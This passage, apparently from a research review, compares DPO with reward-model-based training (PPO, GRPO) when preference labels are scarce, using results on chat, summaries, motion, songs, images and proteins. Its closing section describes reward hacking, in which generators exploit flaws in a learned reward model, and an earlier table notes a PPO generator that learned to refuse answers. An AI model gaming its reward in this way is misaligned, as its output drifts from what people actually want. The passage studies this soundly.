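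The explanation based on wording is the better-supported account of ranking accuracy because it correctly predicts which kinds of new data cause problems. It fits the results for two-word summaries less well. These summaries are close to the one-token case, where the implicit reward should fail on unseen words according to the theory, yet DPO lost almost nothing to the further round of training there. That test did not measure ranking accuracy, though, so its result does not directly contradict the explanation.

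A third possibility is that DPO memorises labels more easily than a reward model does. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) offers the size of the last layer as an explanation. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and representations of 4,096 numbers, a generator's last layer has about 524 million weights, while a reward model's has 4,096. In an experiment with randomly assigned preference labels, DPO's implicit reward fitted the labels and became worse on clean validation data, while the reward model's training loss stayed close to that of random guessing.

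If this happens with real data, DPO would be more vulnerable to mistaken labels, which matter more in a small data set because there are fewer correct labels to outweigh them. But the last layer is only part of a reward model, and developers often train the whole network. Razin and colleagues' reward models fitted more than 99% of their 2,000 chat pairs, so a reward model can memorise a small data set too.

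### Why ranking accuracy is not enough

The Hamiltonian-cycle experiment shows that ranking accuracy is a poor guide to the quality of a DPO generator. Using its implicit reward, the generator ranked 99.3% of new pairs correctly, but none of its own answers was correct.

Accuracy can also mislead in the two-stage method. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that the second stage also depends on reward variance, or how much the reward model's scores differ across the outputs the generator is likely to produce. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, so a reward model can rank every output correctly while giving nearly equal scores to the common ones. Those scores then provide little signal for training the generator to favor one common output over another.

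Suppose that a generator produces outputs A and B about half the time each and almost never produces C, and that A is truly the best and C the worst. Two reward models score them as follows:

| | A | B | C | Pairs in the right order | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate model | 0.01 | 0 | −1 | 3 of 3 | 0.000025 |
| Less accurate model | 1 | −1 | 0 | 2 of 3 | 1 |

The less accurate model wrongly scores C above B, but this hardly matters because the generator almost never produces C. At the start of training, the push towards A is proportional to the gap between the scores of A and B, so it is 200 times stronger with the less accurate model. Multiplying all of the accurate model's scores by a constant would widen this gap, but it would also magnify every other difference, including any errors on rare outputs.

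Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

(reward variance)^(−1/3).

If the variance is a thousand times lower, this minimum time is ten times longer. They also prove that a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower at improving true quality than one that gets almost every pair wrong. The second proof assumes a simplified generator with a separate adjustable number for every output, and both assume exact gradients. But experiments with language models of up to 8 billion parameters showed the same pattern. In some cases, training against an imperfect reward model with high variance worked better than training against the true reward.

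Accuracy still matters, because high variance speeds up training towards whatever the reward model scores highly, even when those scores are wrong. In the chat experiment with 2,000 pairs, the separate reward model was more accurate than the implicit reward and also had a wider average gap between its scores for two replies, at 1.01 standard deviations compared with 0.81. These gaps were measured on a fixed set of test pairs, but the second stage depends on the generator's own outputs.

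A reward model's scores can have high variance for one generator's outputs and low variance for another's, so the best reward model depends on the generator. Developers can check the variance without collecting more labels by sampling several outputs per prompt from the generator they plan to train, scoring them, and seeing how far apart each prompt's scores are.

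## Which method has produced better language models?

In most head-to-head comparisons since 2024, the two-stage method has produced the better language model. Its lead ranges from less than one point on a set of benchmarks to more than ten points in win rate. But almost all of these comparisons used at least 20,000 preference pairs, and most changed several things at once, so it is hard to tell how much the reward model contributed.

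### Early results in favour of DPO

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks when they introduced it in 2023. In the first, GPT-2-large was trained to write positive completions of film reviews. A sentiment classifier labelled the preference pairs, so the true reward was known. Models trained with DPO received higher rewards than those trained with PPO at every KL divergence from the reference model.

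Shi and colleagues attribute this result to a weak reward model, which started from GPT-2-large and was trained for only three passes over the data. That can't be the whole explanation, because PPO also lost when it optimised the classifier's true reward. PPO must therefore have failed to find the best generator for that reward.

The second task was summarising Reddit posts with GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, using about 93,000 human-labelled pairs. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time and PPO's 57% of the time. On news articles, which neither model had trained on, the figures were 36% for DPO and 26% for PPO. People chose DPO's Reddit summaries over PPO's 58% of the time. The reward model may have been partly responsible for PPO's lower win rates, because best-of-N selection, which uses the reward model without PPO, also fell short of DPO's highest win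 rate.

The third task was dialogue, using Anthropic's 170,000 preference pairs. Rafailov and colleagues used a public PPO model instead of training their own, but could not get it to beat the untuned Pythia-2.8B. They therefore used best-of-128 selection as a stand-in for PPO. DPO matched or beat this stand-in, but that is weak evidence about what a well-trained PPO model could do.

### PPO with better tuning

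*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) reports the opposite result from training Llama 2 7B on the same 170,000 dialogue pairs. GPT-4 compared the two generators' replies to 100 prompts and preferred PPO's 42 times and DPO's 30 times, with 28 ties. This alone is weak evidence, since two equally good generators would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in five. But human evaluators also preferred PPO, by 45% to 29%. A separate reward model, not used in training, gave PPO an average score of 0.718 and DPO 0.611, compared with 0.532 before preference training.

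Xu and colleagues attribute PPO's performance to three changes: normalising the advantages, using much larger batches, and slowly updating the reference model towards the model being trained. These changes mattered most for programming. On introductory problems from APPS, a programming benchmark, a 34-billion-parameter model solved 38.6% before reinforcement learning, 18.0% after basic PPO and 44.4% after PPO with all three changes. In dialogue, basic PPO already scored 0.706, so the changes explain little of PPO's lead over DPO.

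They also trained on SafeRLHF, which has over 30,000 pairs. They counted the more helpful reply as preferred when both were safe, and the safer reply otherwise. The table shows the results after they removed some of the pairs. Helpfulness is a reward model's score for the replies relative to those of an existing chatbot, and safety is the share of replies that were safe.

| Training pairs | DPO helpfulness | DPO safety | PPO helpfulness | PPO safety |
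|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | −1.62 | 71.8% | 1.69 | 99.5% |
| Without pairs of two unsafe replies | 2.46 | 80.8% | 5.88 | 92.6% |
| Only pairs of one safe and one unsafe reply | −2.86 | 95.8% | −8.04 | 94.9% |

DPO had a head start in these tests, because its starting model had already trained on the safe replies. From that same starting point, PPO reached 4.47 and 99.6% on the full data. But on the narrowest data DPO did better on both measures. Xu and colleagues explain that the reward model then learned only about safety, and a refusal is always safe, so the PPO generator often declined to answer. (Their headline comparison takes DPO's result from the bottom row and PPO's from the top one.)

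They did not study how to train a good reward model, and they give no accuracy figure for theirs, so it is unclear how good the reward model was when PPO came out ahead.

### The same comparison on five data sets

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained Tülu 2 13B, a chatbot based on Llama 2, with both methods on each of five data sets. Both methods had the same labels. The data set from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare chatbots, had 20,465 pairs, and each of the other four had 60,908. The scores are averages over 11 benchmarks, grouped into six categories.

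| Data set | DPO | PPO | PPO's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | 0.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 54.7 | 55.9 | 1.2 |
| Anthropic Helpful and Harmless | 57.8 | 57.9 | 0.1 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | 0.3 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | 1.2 |

PPO scored higher overall than DPO in every comparison, but by only 0.7 points on average. Its largest advantages were in coding (2.9 points) and safety (2.3), while in truthfulness it scored 2.5 points lower than DPO. The choice of data affected scores far more than the choice of method. Across 14 data sets, DPO's average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0. DPO scored 58.0 with 9,270 pairs from HelpSteer, whose annotators rated aspects such as helpfulness separately, and 58.1 with 158,530 pairs from Anthropic's data.

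Ivison and colleagues also tested the reward models themselves. The 13B reward model behind the UltraFeedback result scored only 61.0% on RewardBench, so PPO beat DPO even with a mediocre reward model. Better ones helped surprisingly little:

| Reward model | RewardBench | Finished generator |
|---|---|---|
| 13B, trained on UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 |
| 13B, trained on six data sets | 79.8 | 61.6 |
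| 70B, trained on UltraFeedback | 73.6 | 62.8 |
| 70B, trained on six data sets | 73.9 | 61.8 |

The larger reward model was more useful for improving maths. With the 70B models and unlabelled prompts from a maths test's training set, PPO raised accuracy on that test from 46% to 62%. The 13B UltraFeedback reward model did worse when the prompts differed from those it had trained on. A reward model fitted to a few thousand pairs may have the same weakness, which would limit how much a developer could gain from extra prompts.

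Ivison and colleagues also compared the two methods on a newer model, Llama 3 8B. They write that DPO did better, but in their results PPO scored higher, 64.9 to 64.1.

### Three differences in one comparison

Comparing ordinary DPO with PPO changes three things at once: whether there is a separate reward model, whether the generator trains on fresh samples of its own outputs, and which algorithm updates it. A few experiments hold one or more of these constant.

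| Comparison | Separate reward model | Fresh samples | Optimiser | Better generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rafailov and colleagues, DPO and PPO | PPO only | PPO only | Different | DPO |
| Xu and colleagues, DPO and PPO | PPO only | PPO only | Different | PPO |
| Ivison and colleagues, DPO and PPO | PPO only | PPO only | Different | PPO |
| Xu and colleagues, iterative DPO and PPO | Both | Both | Different | PPO |
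| Swamy and colleagues, offline and online DPO | Online only | Online only | Same | Online DPO |

In iterative DPO, the generator produces new replies in rounds and a learned reward model labels them. On the dialogue data, iterative DPO scored 0.678 on the outside reward model, compared with 0.611 for DPO and 0.718 for PPO. The learned reward model and fresh samples together therefore account for roughly three-fifths of the gap between DPO and PPO. The rest could come from the optimiser, or from PPO refreshing its samples more often. When GPT-4 compared PPO with iterative DPO, PPO had 36 wins, 28 losses and 36 ties.

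The difference was larger in programming, where test cases gave both methods nearly perfect feedback. The 34B model solved 44.4% of the introductory APPS problems after PPO. After iterative DPO it solved 34.2%, fewer than before training. But when the model had failed to produce a correct program, iterative DPO used a solution from the data set as the preferred output, so some of its training outputs were not newly generated by the model. Neither method needed preference labels, so the result doesn't show how well they use them.

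### Online and offline DPO from the same checkpoint

Swamy and colleagues ran the most tightly controlled comparison. They first trained Pythia models on human-written summaries. The resulting checkpoint was the starting point for both ordinary, or offline, DPO and a reward model, and both trained on the same 92,900 human-labelled pairs. Online DPO then worked as follows:

1. The starting generator produced 25 summaries for every prompt in the preference data.
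2. The reward model ranked them.
3. The highest- and lowest-ranked summaries became a new preference pair.
4. DPO trained a copy of the starting generator on these pairs, with the same hyperparameters and number of steps as offline DPO.

This two-stage method uses DPO as the optimiser in its second stage. GPT-4o judged the results on 600 prompts, and online DPO's win rate was about 10 to 12 points higher than offline DPO's.

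In a second version, the finished offline DPO model generated the 25 summaries and then trained on the new pairs. It improved again, and by more than it did from a second pass over the 92,900 human-labelled pairs. Since people had supplied no further labels, the reward model had learned something from the original pairs that DPO had not yet used.

Swamy and colleagues checked that online DPO was not just exploiting GPT-4o's preferences by scoring each generator on how well it fitted the human preference data, minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model. The extra round of online DPO improved this score too.

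According to the paper, the two methods differed only in their training data. That data differed in several ways: the new pairs came from the generator itself, a reward model labelled them, and each contrasted the best and worst of 25 summaries. An ordinary human-labelled pair may contain two summaries of similar quality. The experiment does not separate the effects of these changes.

### Testing the explanations

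Several researchers had already proposed reasons why online methods win, and Swamy and colleagues tried to rule them out.

One proposal is that feedback on the generator's own samples is inherently more useful. The reward model's labels for those samples add no information about human preferences, and Swamy and colleagues point out that one could in principle compute the best generator for a reward model without sampling from it. But training is never exact, so samples that reveal the generator's current mistakes could still make training more effective.

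The gap may also arise because offline DPO fails to keep the generator close to the reference model, but both versions of DPO used the same form of regularisation here. Earlier work had also found that adding an explicit KL penalty to offline DPO did not close the whole gap.

Swamy and colleagues tested whether online training is an easier optimisation problem. Both methods used the same optimiser, so they examined whether redundant examples make a solution easier to find, much as extra filled-in squares make a Sudoku easier. They added the prompts from the earlier summary-writing stage, which nearly tripled the number of pairs that the reward model labelled, but the win rate barely changed. This suggests that a developer with few labels may not gain much from more unlabelled prompts of the same kind if they already have tens of thousands.

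Reward models might also benefit more than generators from varied data. The human-labelled pairs came from many different models, so to test this, Swamy and colleagues built a narrower set in which the starting generator wrote two summaries per prompt and GPT-4o chose between them. On this set, online DPO from the starting checkpoint only roughly matched offline DPO. But an extra round of online DPO still improved the finished DPO model, which counts against the proposal.

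The tie on the narrower set suggests that much of the original 10- to 12-point difference came from the source of the pairs. When the offline pairs also came from the starting generator, replacing their labels with a reward model's brought no clear gain. Shi and colleagues cite the same experiment as evidence that online DPO cannot improve much on DPO when the generator is too limited, but the improvement in the extra round does not fit that interpretation.

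The remaining proposal is that reward models generalise better to new outputs. They judge outputs more accurately, which supports this, and Swamy and colleagues attribute that accuracy to judging being simpler than generating. The experiments fit this explanation, but they also fit a more practical one, that a reward model helps because it can label new samples without human annotators.

### Fresh samples without a reward model

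A generator trained with DPO can also label its own samples, using its implicit reward. He, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Ultra-DPO*, combine this with ordinary DPO. At each update the generator trains on human-labelled pairs and also on new replies, which it scores with β₁ log(π/π₀). A KL penalty subtracts β₂ log(π/π₀), so the net reward for a new reply is

(β₁ − β₂) · log(π/π₀).

If β₁ is larger than β₂, training further raises the probability of replies it has already made more likely. This could amplify mistakes, so the human-labelled pairs remain the main signal. He et al. report that Ultra-DPO beat DPO, PPO, GRPO and several online preference methods across multiple benchmarks. Fresh samples can therefore help without a separate reward model, though a reward model usually ranks them more accurately.

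He and colleagues also compared ordinary DPO with GRPO on Anthropic's dialogue data. While the generators were still close to the reference model, DPO had the higher win rate at the same KL divergence. As training continued, DPO's win rate peaked and then fell, even though its accuracy on unseen preference pairs kept rising. GRPO's win rate rose throughout the range they tested. Which method produces the better model therefore depends on when training stops, and developers could not have used accuracy on unseen pairs to decide when to stop DPO.

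### What developers use

In 2024, Xu and colleagues noted that ChatGPT and Claude used PPO, while the best results on academic benchmarks often came from DPO. Ivison and colleagues listed Tülu 2, Zephyr and Mixtral-Instruct among the strong open models trained with DPO, which takes less computing power and is easier to run. But they recommended PPO with a large reward model and a good set of AI-generated preferences, or with a smaller reward model if computing power is limited.

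A year later, Swamy and colleagues observed that the most capable models almost always went through a two-stage method. They also pointed to reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, which are trained by reinforcement learning on their own outputs. Such training can often use answers that a program can check, so its success is not evidence that a reward model makes better use of scarce human labels. He and colleagues still described the two-stage method and DPO as the dominant approaches in November 2026.

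Large developers can collect many preferences or have an AI model generate them. Their choice of method reflects computing costs and the quality achievable with plentiful data, so that choice is a poor guide for a project with 2,000 human labels.

### Results with fewer pairs

Swamy and colleagues repeated their comparison on smaller and smaller fractions of the 92,900 pairs, and online DPO's lead stayed at roughly 10 to 12 points. This is the most relevant result on finished language models because the experiment varied the number of human labels and kept the optimiser the same. It suggests that the two-stage method keeps its advantage when labels become scarcer, but not that the advantage grows.

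A constant lead in win rate can still save many labels. If each doubling of the data raises the win rate by 2 points, the trailing method needs five doublings, or 32 times as many labels, to make up a 10-point lead. If each doubling adds 10 points, it needs only twice as many.

Xu and colleagues also trained on one part of the Anthropic data, the "helpful-base" subset. The outside reward model's scores were:

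| Training data | Before preference training | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful-base subset | 0.532 | 0.544 | 0.602 |
| Full set | 0.532 | 0.615 | 0.718 |

On the subset, DPO kept only about a seventh of the improvement it made with the full data, while PPO kept more than a third. This favours PPO, but the subset is also less varied than the full data, so having fewer pairs may not be the cause.

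Ivison and colleagues' smallest comparison used 20,465 preference pairs from Chatbot Arena. PPO scored 1.2 points higher than DPO overall, but only because it scored 12.1 points higher on safety. DPO scored an average of 0.9 points higher across the other five categories. Many Chatbot Arena visitors seem to prefer unsafe replies, and PPO learned less of that preference, so its higher overall score is not clear evidence that it learned more from the labels.

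Other studies with fewer labels tested only direct methods. *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback* (2025) describes a method that adds estimated labels for unpaired replies. With a tenth of UltraFeedback's labels, the resulting model had a length-adjusted win rate of 30.0%, which rose only to 32.4% with all the labels.

*An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) used DPO with very little preference data to improve a small model's sonnets. DPO raised the model's chrF score, which measures how many short strings of characters a text shares with a reference, by 0.28 points with 65 constructed pairs and by 0.19 with 97. With 325 pairs built from only 65 prompts, the model scored best before DPO training. The pairs were not human judgements of quality, and the test did not compare DPO with a reward model, but the results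 show that extra pairs can add little when they repeat the same prompts.

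## Which method has produced better images, motion, music and proteins?

Outside language, most direct comparisons favour DPO. It did better than reward-based reinforcement learning for human motion, for songs, and for images of the kind it had trained on. The main exception was a protein study with 200 labels, in which generators guided by a learned predictor beat DPO. But only the motion study trained both methods on a small set of human preferences. The other studies took their labels from reward models, speech recognition or simulated laboratory tests, so they are better evidence about training algorithms than about how to use scarce human judgements.

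### Human motion with about 2,000 pairs

Sheng and colleagues had 2,216 preference pairs and used about 2,000 for training, keeping a tenth for testing. Both animations in every pair came from MotionGPT, the generator they were tuning.

The reward model's loss included a margin that required a wider gap in score where the labeller's preference was stronger. Its loss on the training pairs fell to zero while its validation loss rose. In the second stage, the generator moved towards motion tokens that were very improbable under the reference model but earned high scores, so the reward and the KL divergence both spiked. Removing dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, made these spikes smaller. But runs with fewer spikes did not produce better motion by the study's measures.

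Those measures rely on networks that turn motions and text descriptions into lists of numbers. Top-1 accuracy is the share of generated motions whose closest description is the one in the prompt, and top-3 accuracy is the share for which that description is among the closest three. FID measures how much the generated motions, as a group, differ from real ones, so lower is better. Variety is the average difference between motions generated from the same prompt.

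| | Top-1 | Top-3 | FID | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real motion | 49.4% | 76.9% | 0.002 | – |
| MotionGPT | 40.5% | 65.8% | 0.178 | 3.50 |
| Two-stage method | 41.5% | 67.3% | 0.217 | 3.20 |
| DPO | 42.6% | 68.9% | 0.219 | 2.52 |

DPO raised top-1 accuracy by 2.1 points and the two-stage method by 1.0. Both made FID slightly worse, and DPO cut variety by 28%.

For the DPO row, Sheng and colleagues replaced the standard DPO loss with the IPO loss and trained only a small adapter. The IPO loss aims for a fixed gap between the two log-ratios, while the standard loss widens it without limit. With the standard loss, top-1 accuracy was 41.8%, only 0.3 points above the two-stage method. With the IPO loss but no adapter, it was 39.4%, lower than MotionGPT's accuracy before preference training. The adapter added 3.2 points, about three times DPO's lead. The paper lists an adapter among the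 settings for DPO but not among those for the two-stage method, so the adapter may account for as much of the lead as the choice of method does.

Adding more pairs barely changed DPO's accuracy, which was 42.2% with a fifth of the data (about 400 pairs), 41.7% with three-fifths and 42.6% with all of it. The extra pairs did improve FID, from 0.252 to 0.219. Most of the gain came from pairs that labellers marked "better" or "much better". Adding pairs with weaker preferences slightly improved the match with the text but worsened FID.

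The study also included a small human test, in which two graduate students compared DPO's and MotionGPT's motions for 50 prompts and picked the better one or declared a tie. DPO won more often than it lost at every sampling temperature tried, from 1.0 to 2.0. But the students did not judge the two-stage method's output, so DPO's ranking above that method is based only on the automatic measures. According to the paper, top-k accuracy and FID correlate poorly with human judgement.

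### Later work on motion

*SoPo* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studies why motion generators trained with DPO still produce bad motions. Its main example is MoDiPO, an earlier method that generates several motions for each description, uses a reward model to pick the best and worst, and trains on those fixed pairs.

They argue that ordinary offline DPO overfits because each description usually has only one set of ranked motions. Training keeps widening the gap between those motions, and the generator learns little beyond avoiding the particular bad ones in the data. If the rejected jump ends in a fall, the generator may learn to stay upright but not to jump.

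Online DPO has different weaknesses in their analysis. It almost never trains on good motions that the generator rarely produces. When every sampled motion is good, it still treats the lowest-ranked one as rejected, so the generator learns to avoid a motion people would like.

SoPo takes the preferred motion from an existing data set and the rejected one from the current generator. It samples several motions and rejects the one with the lowest reward, but only if that reward is below a threshold. Otherwise it trains on the preferred motion alone. On a diffusion model called MDM, SoPo improved the match between motion and text features by 2.91%, compared with 0.66% for MoDiPO. On another, MLD, the improvement was 3.25%. (The paper gives two figures for MoDiPO there, 0.76% in the abstract and −0.01% in the introduction.)

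SoPo needs no new human labels, but it needs a pre-trained reward model that can identify bad motions. It is therefore evidence for the criticism of offline DPO, but not for abandoning reward models. A threshold also requires less accuracy from the reward model than full reinforcement learning does, because small errors in scoring good motions no longer matter.

### Images with labels from reward models

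*Delving into RL for Image Generation with CoT* (Tong, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compared DPO with GRPO on Janus-Pro, an image generator that predicts tokens. Both methods used about 5,600 prompts from T2I-CompBench, a benchmark of detailed scenes with several objects. For DPO, Janus-Pro made four images per prompt, and a reward model scored them. The highest- and lowest-scoring images formed a preference pair. GRPO used the same reward models on groups of four newly generated images. The two methods took similar computing time, about three hours on eight graphics processors with the reward model HPS.

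There were 5,600 preference pairs and no new human labels. Both methods first used a reward model and differed only in how they optimised the generator against it. The human effort went into building the reward models, with ImageReward alone using about 137,000 human-labelled pairs. One of the five reward signals came from the benchmark's own scoring tools.

The table shows scores on T2I-CompBench and on GenEval, a benchmark with short prompts that begin "a photo of".

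| Reward signal | T2I-CompBench, DPO | T2I-CompBench, GRPO | GenEval, DPO | GenEval, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 38.6 | 38.6 | 78.0 | 78.0 |
| HPS | 53.9 | 50.5 | 77.3 | 79.2 |
| ImageReward | 55.7 | 49.8 | 77.7 | 79.3 |
| UnifiedReward | 53.9 | 48.0 | 80.0 | 81.0 |
| Fine-tuned image judge | 55.1 | 53.1 | – | – |
| Benchmark's own tools | 57.8 | 50.0 | 78.9 | 79.4 |

Tong and colleagues report that DPO beat GRPO by an average of 11.53% on T2I-CompBench. This appears to be a relative figure, since the average gap in their table is 5.0 points. GRPO scored higher than DPO in every comparison on GenEval, and its largest lead was 2.42%, or 1.9 points, with HPS as the reward model. With HPS or ImageReward, DPO scored lower on GenEval than the generator had before training.

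DPO overtook GRPO on GenEval when the prompts were more varied. After the researchers tripled the number of prompts with GPT-4o's help, still using HPS, DPO's score rose from 77.3 to 79.3 while GRPO's fell from 79.2 to 78.2. DPO's weakness on unfamiliar prompts may therefore have come partly from a narrow prompt set, which is also common when human labels are scarce. Sampling more images per prompt helped less reliably. DPO's T2I-CompBench score rose from 53.9 with four images to 55.2 with eight, then fell to 52.9 with sixteen.

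The reward models can also be used without further training of the generator, by picking the best of four images. This best-of-4 selection scored between 82.1 and 84.5 on GenEval, higher than either training method achieved with the same reward models, but it requires generating four images for every one kept.

### Songs with automatically measured errors

Song generators often sing the wrong words, repeat lines or stop before the lyrics end. In *Towards Hallucination-Free Music*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce these errors in the song generator LeVo. They generated 86,746 songs, isolated the vocals, transcribed them by machine and calculated the phoneme error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing or added speech sounds divided by the number in the lyrics.

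These measurements yielded 25,459 preference pairs. People checked only 360 songs, to help set the pairing rules. One rule paired two songs for the same prompt if their counts of incorrect phonemes differed by more than 40.

DPO trained on the pairs. For PPO and GRPO, the researchers trained a separate network to predict a song's error rate and used one minus the prediction as the reward. This reward model learned from numerical measurements, so the comparison does not test fitting a Bradley–Terry model to preference pairs.

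| Method | Phoneme error rate | Songs with over 30% errors | Listeners' rating of lyrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original generator | 22.9% | 17.3% | 2.61 |
| Training on preferred songs only | 21.7% | 16.3% | 2.93 |
| DPO | 15.7% | 5.0% | 2.85 |
| Preferred songs, then DPO | 15.5% | 4.8% | 3.16 |
| PPO | 18.0% | 6.7% | 2.79 |
| GRPO | 16.6% | 6.7% | 2.18 |

(The abstract gives GRPO's improvement as 4.7 points, but these results imply 6.3.)

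DPO had the lowest error rate of the three algorithms. Zhang and colleagues attribute the weaker results of PPO and GRPO to giving each song a single score. A two-minute song has about 3,000 tokens, and one score doesn't identify which of them went wrong, so training also penalises tokens that were fine. But DPO's labels also cover whole songs, so this can't be the full explanation.

The reward model is another likely cause. Its predictions were off by about 0.03 on average, which is large compared with the improvement of 0.05 to 0.07. DPO avoided this error because its pairs came straight from the transcriptions, while PPO and GRPO optimised the reward model's predictions. Since the developers could already label new songs automatically, the reward model saved them only the step of transcribing those songs.

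The listening test results did not match the phoneme error rates. Ten professional annotators rated 20 songs from each generator and found GRPO's lyrics less accurate than the original generator's, even though GRPO had a lower phoneme error rate. Training on preferred songs alone barely changed the error rate but was rated higher than DPO. With only 20 songs per method, some of these differences may be due to chance.

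### Proteins with few laboratory measurements

Protein designers usually want to improve a measurable property, which they call fitness, such as how brightly a protein glows or how tightly it binds to a target. A laboratory can typically measure a few hundred to a thousand variants per round. Ranking 200 measured variants yields up to 19,900 preference pairs, but these pairs add no information beyond the 200 measurements.

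*Steering Generative Models with Experimental Data for Protein Fitness Optimization* (Yang, Chu and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a direct comparison at this scale. It compares DPO on a protein language model with methods that train a fitness predictor and use it to steer a diffusion model during sampling, a technique called guidance. The team gave each method 200 sequences with fitness values and repeated the experiment with ten different sets.

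Guidance uses the same reward model as the two-stage method but, unlike that method, doesn't retrain the generator. It is meant to sample from the original distribution reweighted by exp(predicted fitness/β), which is also the target of the two-stage method's second stage.

The researchers tested an enzyme, TrpB, in which 15 positions could change, and a fluorescent protein, CreiLOV, in which all 119 could. Most forms of guidance produced fitter sequences than DPO. DPO worked poorly on CreiLOV and steered well on TrpB at only one of the settings they tried. Guidance also did better in a simulated laboratory campaign, where each round added 100 new sequences and the researchers retrained an ensemble of ten predictors on all the results so far.

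Several features of the comparison favoured guidance. The 200 sequences came from one of the diffusion models, so they matched that generator's output better than the language model's. The researchers did not try DPO on the diffusion models, and they acknowledge that more tuning might have improved DPO's results. The fitness values were also simulated by predictors trained on real measurements, 75,618 for TrpB and 6,842 for CreiLOV. Still, Yang and colleagues point out that guidance needs only its strength tuned. This is a practical advantage when testing each new setting uses up laboratory measurements.

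In *Reinforcement Learning Guides Generative Protein Language Models*, Stocco, Artigues-Lleixà and colleagues (2024) designed proteins to bind EGFR, a receptor involved in cell growth and some cancers, and tested 89 variants in the laboratory. They used their own framework, ProtRL, which supports several training algorithms. The table gives the rounds for which they report the number of binders. Affinity is the dissociation constant in nanomolar, and lower values mean tighter binding. The natural protein measured 47.4.

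| Training | Designs that bound | Best affinity |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on related natural proteins | 3 of 6 | 44.4 |
| Ranked DPO, mostly on public competition data | 9 of 21 | 12.3 |
| GRPO on 37 of the team's own measurements | 16 of 22 | 5.5 |

Two rounds of ranked DPO, run between the last two rows, failed. Both used a very low β of 0.01, and one used the wrong reference model by mistake. The GRPO round raised β to 0.5, restored the right reference model, dropped the public data because its measurements conflicted with the team's own, and added filters based on what had distinguished binders so far. Any of these changes could explain the better result, so the comparison does not show that GRPO beats DPO. The paper also does not describe fitting a reward model to the 37 measurements. The results do show that a few dozen consistent measurements can be enough to improve a protein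 generator that starts close to the goal.

Blalock, Seshadri and Romero used supervised fine-tuning, then PPO with laboratory data, to redesign the protein CreiLOV (*Functional Alignment of Protein Language Models via Reinforcement Learning with Experimental Feedback*). The tuned model produced a larger share of designs that were active and at least half as bright as the original protein than the untuned model did. A 2025 preprint on the same method, *Functional alignment of protein language models via reinforcement learning*, reports improvements over pre-trained models in five protein families. These comparisons are with untuned models, so they do not separate the value of PPO from that of the laboratory data.

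The best-documented success of DPO on proteins used far more data. In *Aligning protein-generative models to experimental fitness with ProteinDPO*, Widatalla, Borah and colleagues (2026) trained a model on about 660,000 stability measurements. Of 45 designs for an influenza protein, 27 were more stable than the original. The researchers also compared their model's scores with those of ThermoMPNN, a separate stability predictor trained on the same collection of measurements. On proteins with two mutations, the DPO model's scores correlated better with measured stability (0.44 to 0.48, compared with 0.41), but ThermoMPNN can handle only one mutation at a time and had to add up its predictions for the two. ThermoMPNN was ahead on one outside data set (0.65 against 0.60), and the DPO model was level or slightly ahead on another. ThermoMPNN therefore had no consistent advantage, unlike the reward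 models in the text experiments.

Stocco, Garibbo and Ferruz (2025) conclude in their review, *Steering Generative Models for Protein Design*, that it is still unclear which approach works better under which conditions. They consider the lack of good scoring measures a bigger obstacle than the choice of algorithm.

### Why does the motion result differ from the language results?

A small data set alone doesn't explain it, because Razin et al. and Shi et al. found that reward models for chat outperformed DPO's implicit reward with similarly few preference pairs.

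The starting network probably matters more. A chat reward model begins with a language model trained on an enormous amount of text, so it only has to learn from a few thousand labels which of its existing features people care about. MotionGPT was trained on a much smaller collection of movements and showed signs of overfitting even before preference training. A reward model for motion may therefore have had to learn what good movement looks like from the 2,000 pairs. Sheng and colleagues do not report its accuracy on new pairs, so this is hard to confirm. In theory, too, DPO should do better when the reward model is poor but the generator is adequate.

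The result could also be due to the measures used. A one-point lead on a retrieval test, with no human comparison of the two methods, is much weaker evidence than the human and GPT-4 judgements in the language studies. The song experiment shows how far automatic scores can differ from listeners' judgements.

The source of the pairs is a further difference, and it fits the other fields as well:

| Study | Labels | Did the DPO pairs come from the generator being trained? | Better method |
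|---|---|---|---|
| Sheng and colleagues, motion | about 2,000 human pairs | Yes | DPO |
| Tong and colleagues, images | 5,600 pairs from reward models | Yes | DPO on familiar prompts, GRPO on GenEval |
| Zhang and colleagues, songs | 25,459 pairs from transcriptions | Yes | DPO |
| Yang and colleagues, proteins | 200 simulated measurements | No | Guidance by a predictor |

In most of the language comparisons where DPO did worse, the preference pairs came from models other than the one being trained. A reward model can then help by labelling the generator's own outputs, but it helps less when the pairs already come from the generator, as Swamy and colleagues found in summarisation. The pattern across media suggests that DPO's result on motion depended on collecting labels for MotionGPT's own output, and that DPO might have done worse with 2,000 pairs from another motion generator. This pattern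 rests on only four studies, which also differ in generator, algorithm and type of label.

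## How does each method go wrong when labels are few?

With few labels, a generator soon starts producing outputs that the labelled pairs barely cover. In the two-stage method, the reward model scores some of these outputs wrongly, and the second stage trains the generator to produce the ones scored too high. DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but its loss does little to constrain outputs outside the data, and its generators also get worse if training goes too far.

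### Over-optimising a reward model

Reward hacking, also called over-optimisation, ruined some of Sheng and colleagues' runs on human motion. The standard measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs of outputs, then trained smaller reward models on 90% of those labels. As they optimised a GPT-3 generator against a small reward model, the large model's score rose and then fell, while the small model's score kept rising.

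Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting generator. The judge's score closely followed

- d(a − b·d) for best-of-N selection
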